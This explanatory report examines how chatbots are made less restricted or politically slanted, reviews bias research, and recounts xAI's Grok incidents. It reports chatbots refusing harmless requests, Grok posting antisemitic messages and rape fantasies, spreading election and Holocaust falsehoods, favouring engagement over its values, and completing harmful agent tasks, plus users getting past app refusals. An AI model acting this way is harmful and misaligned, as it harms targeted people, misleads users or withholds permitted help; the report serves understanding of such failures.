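# Chatbots built with fewer restrictions or a political stance, and what this does to their accuracy

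## How is a chatbot given fewer restrictions or a political stance?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. It is built on a language model, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that a developer adjusts during training until the model can predict which words are likely to follow any stretch of text. The finished product also includes instructions, search tools and filters. Most large developers use these additions, and much of the training, to make their chatbots decline some requests, hedge on contested subjects and stay polite. The training, instructions and filters that do this are the chatbot's guardrails. A refusal is a reply in which the chatbot declines to answer or to take a position.

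A lightly restricted chatbot has fewer guardrails than its main competitors. A politically tuned model is one that its developer has deliberately moved towards or away from a political outlook. The best-known product is Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI (part of SpaceX since February 2026) built as a rival to chatbots that Musk considered too politically correct. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a think-tank study of seven chatbots, covers two more. Gab, a conservative social media company, fine-tuned its chatbot Arya to answer from a right-wing perspective. Truth Search, on Donald Trump's network Truth Social, runs on the search engine Perplexity but cites only a handful of conservative outlets. Independent developers also publish "uncensored" models, which answer nearly any request. Some models follow a government's position. DeepSeek's models, from China,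 respond to many questions that are sensitive for the Chinese government with a refusal or stock praise of China.

### What training changes

Developers first train every model on a large amount of text, mostly from the web. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model nearly all of its facts, along with styles and opinions of every kind. Developers can influence what the model learns by choosing which documents to include.

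*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the training data of three openly documented models and used an automatic classifier to sort the documents by political leaning. Only about one in twenty documents in the bulk text used for initial training leaned either way, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. The smaller datasets used for later training had less political content but a stronger left skew, up to about 6.3 to one. The models' positions on eight policy issues closely matched the positions in their data, with an average correlation of 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match). However, eight issues provide few data points, and a correlation cannot establish that different text would have produced a different model.

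Pretraining affects everything the model does afterwards, and it is the slowest choice to reverse, because the developer must either train again from the start or mask its effects with later training. Outsiders can rarely inspect it. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company's public description of that model, describes the pretraining data in part of one sentence, as public data, internally generated data and other data the company has the rights to use.

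A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. All later training is called post-training, and it usually begins with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. The model learns to do what the examples do, such as declining requests for medical advice or arguing for lower taxes. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that fine-tuning rewrites the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a surface layer to a neutral model.

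Fine-tuning can change a model's answers on subjects its training examples don't cover. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets, half of them political, and gave each version a 62-question quiz that places people on a political map. In most cases the scores changed significantly, and they changed about as often after training on non-political text as on political text. Rewording the prompt also changed many of the scores. The result is at least as much evidence that the quiz is unreliable as it is evidence about the models' politics.

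The next stage is training on human preferences. People, or other models in their place, compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Much of chatbots' caution seems to come from this stage. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested OLMo 3.1 Instruct, an open model whose developer releases the intermediate versions, after each stage of training. The model's preference for harmless options stayed flat through fine-tuning and jumped at preference training. A sibling model went through the same stages without any jump. Its raters had judged answers on the quality of their reasoning, while the first model's raters had judged them on how an assistant should behave, so what the raters compare appears to matter more than the technique.

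In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) tested how post-training as a whole changes political language by giving 84 sentence openings to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The earlier version completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and called abortion access "a right, not a privilege". The later version described the health plan neutrally and listed arguments on both sides of abortion. However, Tam could still find the pattern of activity inside the model that separates Republican from Democratic language, and amplifying it can still make text more partisan. The study covers only one small model, but it suggests that post-training can make a model sound balanced without removing the partisan material underneath.

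Researchers disagree about which stage of training produces a political lean. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3 leaned the same way before and after post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven models before and after post-training by asking which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented incidents. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds of favouring China to about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models moved towards their maker's country or region, but chance alone would produce such a split fairly often, and only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. The two findings conflict less than the titles suggest, because web text is full of argument about welfare and migration, an obvious source for a lean on those subjects in pretraining, while fictional border incidents leave more room for later training to influence the answers. Models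 also answer such questions erratically before post-training, so a near-neutral score may hide a lean. Pretraining text probably sets a default lean, which developers can change most cheaply in post-training.

Reversing a political lean is harder to predict, because the result depends on the type of training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built eleven training sets from survey questions, running from all-Republican to all-Democratic answers in steps of ten percentage points. On the subjects the training covered, the models' answers were more lopsided than the training data. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought every version back to the middle. A common form of preference training on the same mixture left the lean almost unchanged, and some sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore balance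 with any mixture.

The effects of post-training carry over to every product built on the model. Outsiders mostly learn about this training by testing the model, because few developers publish the training examples or the instructions they give to raters. If the model's weights are public, other people can also remove the training that makes it refuse some requests.

### Instructions, sources and filters

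The remaining layers do not change the model's weights. The system prompt is a set of instructions given to the model before a conversation begins, and it normally takes precedence over what the user types. It can set a tone, forbid a subject or tell the model which sources to distrust. It can work only with what the model learned in training, and it applies only in the product where the developer places it, so the same model may run under quite different instructions elsewhere. Within that product, it applies to every conversation, including ones its author did not anticipate.

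The main attraction of using a system prompt is speed. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) point out in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that a developer can change one instantly by editing text. Within months, Anthropic changed the prompts for its chatbot Claude from permitting some violent or sexual creative writing to forbidding graphic versions of it. xAI rewrote the lines on political incorrectness in Grok's prompt more than once in one week of July 2025. Developers can reverse a change just as quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI immediately withdrew a line about sources critical of Musk and Trump after users spotted it.

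Users could spot it because xAI lets them see Grok's prompts. Most companies keep theirs secret and instruct the model not to reveal them. Even published prompts may be incomplete. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that a line xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 did not appear in the published history.

Retrieval means letting the chatbot search the web, or a chosen set of documents, and answer from what it finds. The developer who picks the sources has a good deal of influence over the answer without changing the model. In an experiment on 210 controversial questions, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, added documents that were accurate but argued only one side. When such documents made up about a fifth of the debate material on a topic, the answers of all four models tested shifted towards that side, and more documents produced a larger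 shift. Fact-checking would not have caught this, because the documents contained no false claims. A fixed quota of two documents for, two against and one neutral, plus an instruction to be even-handed, brought the average stance close to balance again without retraining.

Retrieval affects only the answers for which the chatbot searches, and a developer can undo its effect by changing the list of sources. Citations show outsiders which sources the chatbot used, but not which ones the developer excluded. A narrow list does not always determine the answer. In Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025), Truth Search and Perplexity's own site gave generally similar answers to seven questions, though they had no source in common.

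The last means of control is the filter, a separate program that inspects the user's request before it reaches the model, or the reply before it reaches the user, and blocks what it recognises as forbidden. According to its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI trains its filters on a mix of artificial and real usage data, and tests the model's own refusals separately. A filter affects only the subjects it can detect, and only on the service where it runs. The operator can switch it off at once.

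Users can't easily tell a filter from a refusal by the model, though an error sometimes reveals the filter. When *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Chinese models on Taiwan's status, Qwen3 Max returned web error codes on sensitive prompts, which suggests that something intercepted the prompts before they reached the model. Running a model's public weights on a private computer avoids such a filter but doesn't remove the effects of training. DeepSeek R1's avoidance of sensitive subjects persisted even in smaller models trained on its output.

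### Fewer restrictions and a stance are separate choices

Removing restrictions makes a chatbot answer more of what people ask, with less hedging and perhaps more swearing, while adding a political stance changes which side its answers favour. A developer can do either without the other. An uncensored model might write fierce pamphlets for both a socialist and a libertarian without favouring either. DeepSeek-V3, on the other hand, showed a political stance while refusing very little. *R1dacted* (2025) tested it on 10,030 prompts about subjects that a related model, DeepSeek's R1, tends to censor. V3 refused only 48 of them, but gave 1,296 a stock reply that was favourable to China and didn't answer the question.

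A chatbot with fewer restrictions also usually still has some. In xAI's own tests, reported in its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the model complied with almost no harmful requests in chat, and a separate filter screened what users typed. The model did worse when it had tools to act with, carrying out about 30 per cent of harmful tasks. xAI mainly loosened Grok's treatment of opinion, humour and offence.

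Developers often loosen a chatbot's restrictions and give it a political stance together, sometimes in neighbouring lines of one prompt, so the two are easy to confuse. According to PolitiFact, Grok's prompt in July 2025 included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which loosened a restriction, and another to assume that media viewpoints are biased, which set a position on whom to believe.

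A model can have political leanings before anyone adds guardrails. In Tam's comparison, Llama took the right's side on one subject and the left's on another before post-training, although nobody had chosen either position. Removing guardrails therefore may not produce the unbiased model that people who want them removed often expect. It can still make a chatbot more even-handed if the restriction was itself slanted, for example if the chatbot joked about one party's leaders but refused to joke about the other's.

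### Four ways a reply can differ

Suppose an invented city, Eastmere, limits rent increases. Afterwards, yearly rent rises for existing tenants fall from 6 per cent to 2 per cent, evictions fall by a tenth, and construction of new rental homes falls by a fifth. Someone asks a chatbot whether the rent cap worked. A plain reply would give all three figures and add that the answer depends on what one wants from housing policy. Here are four other replies.

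| What differs | The reply | Are its factual statements true? |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Sort of. Rent rises dropped from 6 per cent to 2 and evictions fell by a tenth, but building tanked by a fifth. Whether that's a win depends on what you're after. Spare me the slogans." | Yes |
| Values | "Yes. Rent rises fell from 6 per cent to 2, evictions by a tenth and building by a fifth. Keeping people in their homes matters more than the pace of construction." | Yes |
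| Selection | "Since the cap, yearly rent rises have fallen from 6 per cent to 2, and evictions are down by a tenth." | Yes |
| Falsehood | "Since the cap, rents have gone down, evictions have fallen by a tenth and building has carried on as before." | No |

The blunt reply may annoy the reader, but it contains all the information in the plain one. The other reply openly takes a side on values. A reader who cares more about new homes can use the same figures to reach the opposite conclusion, and fact-checking could not settle that disagreement.

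Selection is harder to notice, because every figure in the third reply is correct and only a reader who already knows about the building slump can tell that something is missing. An opponent of the cap could do the same by quoting only the construction figure. Media researchers call this informational bias, and Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, measured how much of it passes from news articles into chatbot answers. They gave models a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on the same event, and checked which facts appeared in the answers. Across eight models, the answers reproduced between 41 and 66 per cent of the facts that slanted each side's account. Within a model family, larger models reproduced more of these facts than smaller ones. Telling two of the models to be neutral mostly made their answers less complete. The human annotators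 agreed only moderately on which facts were slanted, so the percentages are more useful for comparing models than as exact quantities.

A chatbot can also leave out of its answer material that appeared in its reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 99 censored topics. In nearly every case, the reasoning contained more of the sensitive terms than the answer did. Reasoning tends to be longer than the final answer, so part of that gap would probably appear on any subject.

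Only the fourth reply would lose marks in an ordinary test of accuracy, because Eastmere's rents rose more slowly but did not fall, and building fell. The politeness of the fourth reply and the rudeness of the first do not affect their accuracy. A selective reply can easily become false, however. A reply that leaves out the building slump is incomplete, and adding that the cap "had no downside for housing supply" would make it false.

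## Why do developers do this, and are ordinary chatbots already slanted?

In an April 2023 interview on Fox News, Elon Musk accused OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, of training its model to lie, and proposed a rival named TruthGPT that would pursue the truth as far as it could. When his company xAI announced Grok that November, it promised a witty chatbot with a rebellious streak that would answer "spicy" questions most other systems refused, and said that AI tools should be useful to people of all political views.

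Other developers who loosen a chatbot's restrictions or change its politics give similar reasons. They object that ordinary chatbots refuse too many requests, lean left and restrict what adults may read and write. Some also see unmet demand for such products, and some owners want a product that reflects their own convictions.

The easiest complaint to defend is that chatbots refuse harmless requests. A chatbot that reacts to alarming words can block a question such as how to kill a Python process (stop a stuck computer program). In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 2 250 safe questions that resembled unsafe ones, and it refused more than a third outright. Companies' chatbots still differ widely in how often they refuse political requests. *LLMs as voting advice machines* compared how models responded when given a description of a voter and asked to recommend a party. Google's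 Gemini 3 Flash refused 91.7 per cent of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast 6.7 per cent. Google's caution is defensible, since a chatbot that tells millions of people how to vote has a lot of power. But refusing doesn't help a voter who has already stated some views and wants to know which party is closest to them.

The free-expression argument is that a handful of companies decide what the most popular chatbots will write, and that rules against offensive content also block satire, crude fiction and unpopular opinions that anyone may legally publish elsewhere. Chatbots differ from social media, as Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan told Schaul (2026) in the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* Social media platforms mostly sort what people have written, while a chatbot produces political speech directly. This strengthens the argument by giving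 the developer's rules more influence, but it also makes the developer partly responsible for what the chatbot writes, so loosening those rules is only partly comparable to letting other people speak.

Some developers hope to serve customers whom the large companies neglect. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, also sees a public benefit. In Harrison (2025), *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, he argues that a choice of models with different politics would lower the stakes, because no company would be dictating values to everyone. But he worries that people would pick models that only tell them what they already believe. His essay *AI's Political Architecture* describes two possible outcomes: healthy competition between informed political views, and a media system controlled by billionaires. Demand for partisan chatbots is uncertain. In a survey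 by Hall and two colleagues, Americans preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's position, although people don't always buy what they say they prefer.

Any of these choices can reflect an owner's convictions. The best defence of them is that newspaper owners have always been free to take a side, and readers can allow for the slant if they know what it is. Gab discloses Arya's slant by advertising it as "built with Christian values and conservative principles". Musk promotes Grok as "truth-seeking", but users can't tell from that which way it might lean.

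Researchers can test the claim that ordinary chatbots lean left, unlike the other reasons. If the claim is true, a developer who moves a model to the right may be correcting a bias instead of adding one.

### Do mainstream chatbots lean left?

Early researchers mostly used opinion polls and political quizzes to test models for political slant. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to American poll questions with the answers of 60 demographic groups, and found that training on human feedback had moved models towards the views of liberal, well-educated people. A year later David Rozado gave 11 quizzes to 24 chatbots, and most came out left of centre. Developers have since replaced those models, and some of the early results depended on details of the test. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT for its own positions,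 and for those of an average Democrat and an average Republican. When Colin Fraser reversed the order of the two parties, ChatGPT's own positions agreed with the Republican's most of the time.

Quizzes are easy to run and repeat, so researchers, including those at Brookings, still use them. Their main fault is that they ask a chatbot to agree or disagree with short statements, which few users ask it to do. They also reduce politics to one or two numbers, so a model that gave socialist answers to half the questions and libertarian answers to the other half could score as a moderate. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) audited many models and concluded that a single left-right scale is not enough.

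Open answers are closer to what users see, but someone has to judge their slant. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and collected 180,126 judgements of which way the answers leaned. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, about four times as much as Google's. xAI's models came second, also leaning left, despite the company's talk of unbiased answers.

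Agreement between the parties is the most persuasive part of this study because it makes the result hard to dismiss as Republican oversensitivity. But that agreement does not show that the answers were wrong. Most of the topics, such as the death penalty, depend on values that facts can't settle, and Hall accepts that an answer can be accurate without seeming neutral. Instructing the models to be neutral made their answers more ambivalent, and people then saw less slant in them.

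In June 2026, the Washington Post put questions from that study to six newer models. Schaul, who ran the test, limited each answer to 30 words and marked by hand whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the left-only figures for the other five models as 70 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 for Arya, 43 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 40 for Grok 4.3 and 7 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which presented both sides nearly every time. Schaul ran each question five times, and the results were fairly stable.

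Both chatbots whose owners promote them as alternatives to liberal AI gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones, though Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model. One of those answers, on transgender rights, matched Musk's position, and The Decoder infers that someone at xAI had intervened on that subject. A single answer is weak evidence of intervention, but the New York Times had already found in 2025 that changes to Grok's instructions moved many of its answers to the right.

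OpenAI and Google told the Post that they could not reproduce its findings, and Anthropic objected that the test did not resemble ordinary use. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, checked both complaints by repeating the experiment on two of the models. It got similar results with the Post's instructions. It then removed the word limit, next the rest of the system prompt (which also asked for ninth-grade English), and finally the questions that did not reflect a real dispute between the parties. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell at every step.

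| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, fringe questions removed | 15.8% | 0% |

One of the fringe questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Schaul scored "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although most Republicans would reject it. The essay kept only questions on which at least 30 per cent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. That rule is reasonable, but the last drop in the table comes from changing the questions, not from a change in the models' behaviour.

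A chatbot can also mention both sides and still favour one. When the essay's author had two newer models grade the remaining answers for this, 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5 per cent of Claude's. Most of the preference was mild, and only 10.5 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers were graded as solidly left. The graders were made by OpenAI and Anthropic, the same companies whose models were being graded, though the author checked samples by hand and found few errors. The Post's headline figure therefore exaggerates how one-sided ChatGPT is in normal use, but GPT-5.5 still leaned left under the fairest conditions anyone tried.

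Political slant is hard to judge partly because the meanings of left and right vary over time and between countries. Scepticism about tariffs was a respectable Republican position until Donald Trump changed the party's policy, so a model that still gives the same economic argument now scores further left. Many conservatives outside the United States support public health care, which counts as a left-wing position in American scoring.

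Paired prompts avoid some of these problems. A tester sends two matching requests, such as for essays for and against a higher minimum wage, and checks whether the chatbot puts equal effort into both. This avoids having to decide where the political centre is, but somebody must still judge whether the two essays are equally good. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that two grading models disagreed about some pairs, apparently because one of them, Claude, put more weight on comparable substance and presentation. The evidence may also favour one side, and an honest pair of essays would then be unequal.

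Developers' own figures can look reassuring because of which responses they include. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That total includes non-political responses, such as recipes and spreadsheet formulas, so the estimate is little help in judging how often political answers are slanted.

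### What happens when a chatbot must name a candidate?

A forced choice removes the option of presenting both sides. On 21 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, the research and design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and state governor. It asked about each race three times. Each time, Convovo named the race and told the model to pick one candidate and not to hedge. It used the companies' APIs, which let programmers send requests directly to a model, and allowed both models to search the web.

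Among answers that named a Democrat or a Republican, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97 per cent of the time and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 92 per cent of the time. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) wrongly presents the second figure as a share of races in its headline. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, counted the refusals in Convovo's published data. Of 1,437 answers from each model, GPT refused to choose in 313 and Grok in 375. GPT therefore picked a Democrat in about 75 per cent of all its answers, and Grok picked a Republican in about 66 per cent.

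GPT's and Grok's picks often differed from each other and from the district's partisan lean. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's report of 24 October, GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Grok was more likely to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a scandal, such as accusations of sexual harassment.

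These percentages show the direction of a lean much better than its strength. A model that only slightly prefers one party could pick it in every race, just as a voter who mildly prefers the Democrats may vote for them every time. So GPT's 97 per cent is compatible with the mostly moderate lean in GPT-5.5's open answers.

OpenAI replied that a developer interface and a prompt "explicitly demanding a candidate recommendation" do not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Convovo's results support this, because both companies' consumer apps declined to answer the question. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, later got recommendations out of the apps with simple workarounds, and they largely matched the earlier results. Few people seem likely to use such workarounds. Only 8 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they use chatbots for election information,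 and most of them want to know where candidates stand. Parikh worries more that the same lean could affect less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election. That is plausible, but Convovo did not test it.

A user who states some opinions seems to get a very different result. In *LLMs as voting advice machines*, Grok 4.1 Fast split its recommendations almost evenly between the parties, 45 per cent to 48, across voters ranging from liberal to conservative. Researchers at Stanford APARC, a centre for the study of Asia, found a similar pattern when they gave five models profiles of invented voters before Japan's election of February 2026. Changing a voter's policy views moved the choice of party by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing demographic details moved it by 7 points at most. Grok 4.1 Fast is older than the model Convovo tested, so the comparison is rough,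 but a model's own lean probably matters most when the user gives it no other information.

### Where does the lean come from?

Convovo's results suggest that the two models' leans have different sources. At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated 30 races with web search off and the candidates' names in the prompt. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of them, which suggests that its lean is in the weights. Grok refused to choose in 27 races and chose the Democrat in the other three. In a larger run of the same kind, with each race tested three times, Grok refused every time in 441 of 479 races and GPT in 43.

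Parikh concludes that Grok's searches determine its choices. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39 per cent of Grok's search results, the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23 per cent, and X, Musk's social network, in 41 per cent. GPT relied more on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT also searched more for candidates' positions on health care and abortion, and sometimes ignored the Republican entirely, while Grok searched more for immigration, taxes, crime and energy.

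The evidence about Grok is weaker than that conclusion suggests. A refusal does not show that a model has no preference, and the test without search also added the candidates' names and parties, so removing search was not the only change. Something must lead Grok to choose those search terms and sources. Parikh suspects that both models were searching for material to support a lean they already had. Every request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens (short pieces of text) that Convovo had not written and could not read. They may have been a system prompt, and nobody outside xAI knows whether they mentioned politics.

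One plausible source of a political lean in a model's weights is the left skew that Ceron and colleagues found in training data, while Santurkar's early results pointed to human feedback. Sakhawat and colleagues report that closed commercial models score as more culturally progressive than models with public weights. Companies' later choices could explain this gap, but the two groups differ in many other ways, including the text they were trained on.

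The LessWrong essay suggests how training could produce a left lean that nobody intended. Developers teach models to trust scientific journals, public health agencies and established news organisations, whose conclusions on subjects such as climate change and vaccines sound liberal in American politics. The essay cites work by Fulay and colleagues (2024), who trained reward models, the programs that score answers during preference training, solely to prefer true statements. These models still tended to develop a modest left lean. The essay also suggests that models that learn to avoid racist abuse may come to avoid ordinary praise for Republican politicians too, because much of that abuse appears next to such praise online, but it offers no direct test of this.

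Its experiments with the Post's prompt suggest how the lean and later training interact. GPT-5.5 became more one-sided when it had less room to write, although the instructions didn't mention politics. Even the line "Do not give the essay a title" seemed to have an effect, though the differences between individual lines were within the margin of error. If the effect is real, it may be because the line implied that the answer should be an essay, which usually argues for one side. The paper argues that training leaves these models with a mild left lean and also teaches them to compensate for it, and that short or essay-like answers interfere with the compensation. Tam's finding that partisan patterns survive post-training fits this explanation.

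## What happened when xAI adjusted Grok?

When xAI opened Grok to paying subscribers of X in December 2023, users found that it gave progressive answers about social justice, climate change and transgender people, a lean that Musk had promised to avoid. David Rozado gave it the Political Compass, a quiz whose scores can change with the wording of the prompt. Grok scored as left-wing and libertarian, slightly more so than ChatGPT. Musk replied that xAI would take "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral".

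When the psychologist Jordan Peterson complained about Grok's "woke" answers, Musk replied that xAI had trained it on the internet, which was "overrun with woke nonsense", TechCentral reported. Ceron and colleagues found a left skew in other models' training data, which gives this explanation some support. TechCentral objects that credible research on a subject such as climate change doesn't shift with the political mood, so a model trained on it won't either. xAI has not disclosed what it changed in response to the quiz results.

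The company's next known adjustment made Grok more cautious. After Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 presidential election, Grok falsely told users that the Democrats could no longer change their candidate because the ballot deadline had passed in nine states. Several secretaries of state, the officials who run elections in most states, asked for a correction, and in August xAI made Grok send people with election questions to the government site vote.gov.

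### The first prompt scandals

Musk promoted Grok 3, released in February 2025, as "so based", internet slang for holding unfashionable and usually right-wing views without apology. As proof, he posted an answer that called the technology news site The Information "garbage". Axios' *Musk's "based" Grok 3 takes the middle of the road* (2025) reported that Grok gave a mild reply when asked about the same site, calling it a solid source. After a day of testing, Axios judged Grok 3 edgier in wording than its rivals but "more mainstream than not". Musk's screenshots were a poor guide to what other people would see, and those that critics posted later may be equally unrepresentative.

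That month users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added it without asking anyone. According to Fortune, he also said that this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line as soon as people complained. Babuschkin's explanation may well be true, and it means one employee could change Grok's answers to every user about the company's owner without a review catching it.

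A second unapproved change followed three months later. On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering questions on unrelated subjects with replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that presents violence against white farmers there as a campaign of extermination. A month earlier, Grok had answered that no trustworthy source supported Musk's claims on the subject. In a statement that the technology blogger Gruber (2025) reproduces, xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" of the prompt at about 3.15 a.m. on 14 May, which had directed Grok to give a set response on a political topic. The company restored the old prompt within hours.

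Gruber mocked the statement's passive voice because it left out who had made the change. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that Musk often shared similar claims and posted several more the day after the incident, which is reason to suspect him but doesn't prove that he made the change. Grok also gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of the new instruction, but Platformer warns against relying on it because chatbots readily invent explanations of their own behaviour.

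Whoever wrote the instruction may have wanted to change only Grok's answers to questions about South Africa, but a system prompt applies to every conversation.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and by promising better checks. A few days later Grok expressed doubt about how many Jews the Nazis had murdered in the Holocaust, and then maintained that historians disputed the total, which is false. Grok's replies attributed the first answer to the change of 14 May. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected.

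### July 2025

In June, Grok said in answer to a question about political violence that right-wing violence in America tended to be more deadly, a claim several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On Friday 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". *The Verge* reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* that the company added new lines to Grok's public prompt at 7.01 p.m. Eastern time that Sunday, and that it could have made other, unpublished changes.

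Grok's answers had already begun to worry some users. Asked whether electing more Democrats would be a bad thing, it replied that this "would be detrimental". It cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and recommended the foundation's Project 2025, a plan for a Republican government. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI, who attributed the shift to the new public lines. The timing is uncertain, because *No, Grok, No*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a comment from someone who saw that exchange, checked the published prompts and found that they hadn't changed. If that person was right, something else caused the shift, perhaps the sources Grok retrieved.

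Late on 7 July, xAI updated the code that feeds posts from X to Grok. The next day the @grok account, which answers users publicly on X, posted a stream of antisemitic messages. In one thread it identified a woman in a photograph as "Cindy Steinberg", the name on a troll account that had celebrated the deaths of children in that week's Texas floods, and drew attention to the surname. Asked who could best deal with such "anti-white hate", it named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a robot villain in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*.

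Besides attacking Jews, Grok produced graphic fantasies about the rape of Will Stancil, a lawyer in Minnesota, when users prompted it to. In Polish, it swore at the prime minister, Donald Tusk, and attacked his nationalist opponents. xAI switched off the account's text replies at 3.13 p.m. Pacific time. Later that day, the company removed the line about politically incorrect claims from the public prompt, according to an update to *Ars Technica*'s *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"*.

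xAI apologised that weekend. Its explanation was that Monday's update had restored a block of old instructions by mistake and that these had stayed active for 16 hours. Two sets of instructions were therefore in play that week.

| | New lines in the public prompt | Old lines restored by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Giving offence | "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", if well substantiated | "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"; be "maximally based and truth seeking" |
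| The media | "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" | "do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media" |
| Evidence | Look for diverse sources representing all parties | Give no links or citations; make clear when guessing |
| The user's post | No comparable line among the additions | Reflect its tone, context and language; reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging" |
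| In force | From 6 July; xAI removed the line on political incorrectness on 8 July and brought it back on 15 July | From about 11 p.m. on 7 July to the afternoon of 8 July, Pacific time |
| Who could read them | Anyone, on GitHub | Only some lines: the one on mainstream media had been public since May, but the one on offending people was in no published prompt |

The two sets of instructions are similar on the media and political correctness. The biggest difference is that the public ones require evidence, while the old ones require a lively reply that matches the style of the person asking. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* quotes the public prompt, which also told Grok not to mention its assumption about media bias to the user.

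### What caused the antisemitic posts?

According to xAI, the fault was in code separate from the language model. The evidence for this is mostly about where and when the trouble occurred. It ended once the company shut off the account and deleted the old code, and xAI stated that no other service using its models was affected. Mowshowitz, writing the next day, also had seen no reports of similar behaviour in the private version of Grok, which people use in a separate tab.

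Faulty code explains how the instructions reached Grok, but not why anyone had written them. Outsiders cannot confirm the account because the published prompts did not include the line about offending people. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025) therefore urged xAI to update its public collection automatically whenever it changed a prompt. xAI called the instructions "deprecated", which implies that Grok had run with them before. If so, something else must have been different in July. Perhaps the old lines had worse effects in combination with the new public ones, or the model had changed.

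xAI experimented with removing or changing Grok's instructions to find which ones mattered, and blamed three lines, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. One was the line about offending the politically correct. The other two had no political content. They were instructions to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these two led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its values and to reinforce whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech. The company gave no figures for these experiments, so nobody else can judge how much each line contributed.

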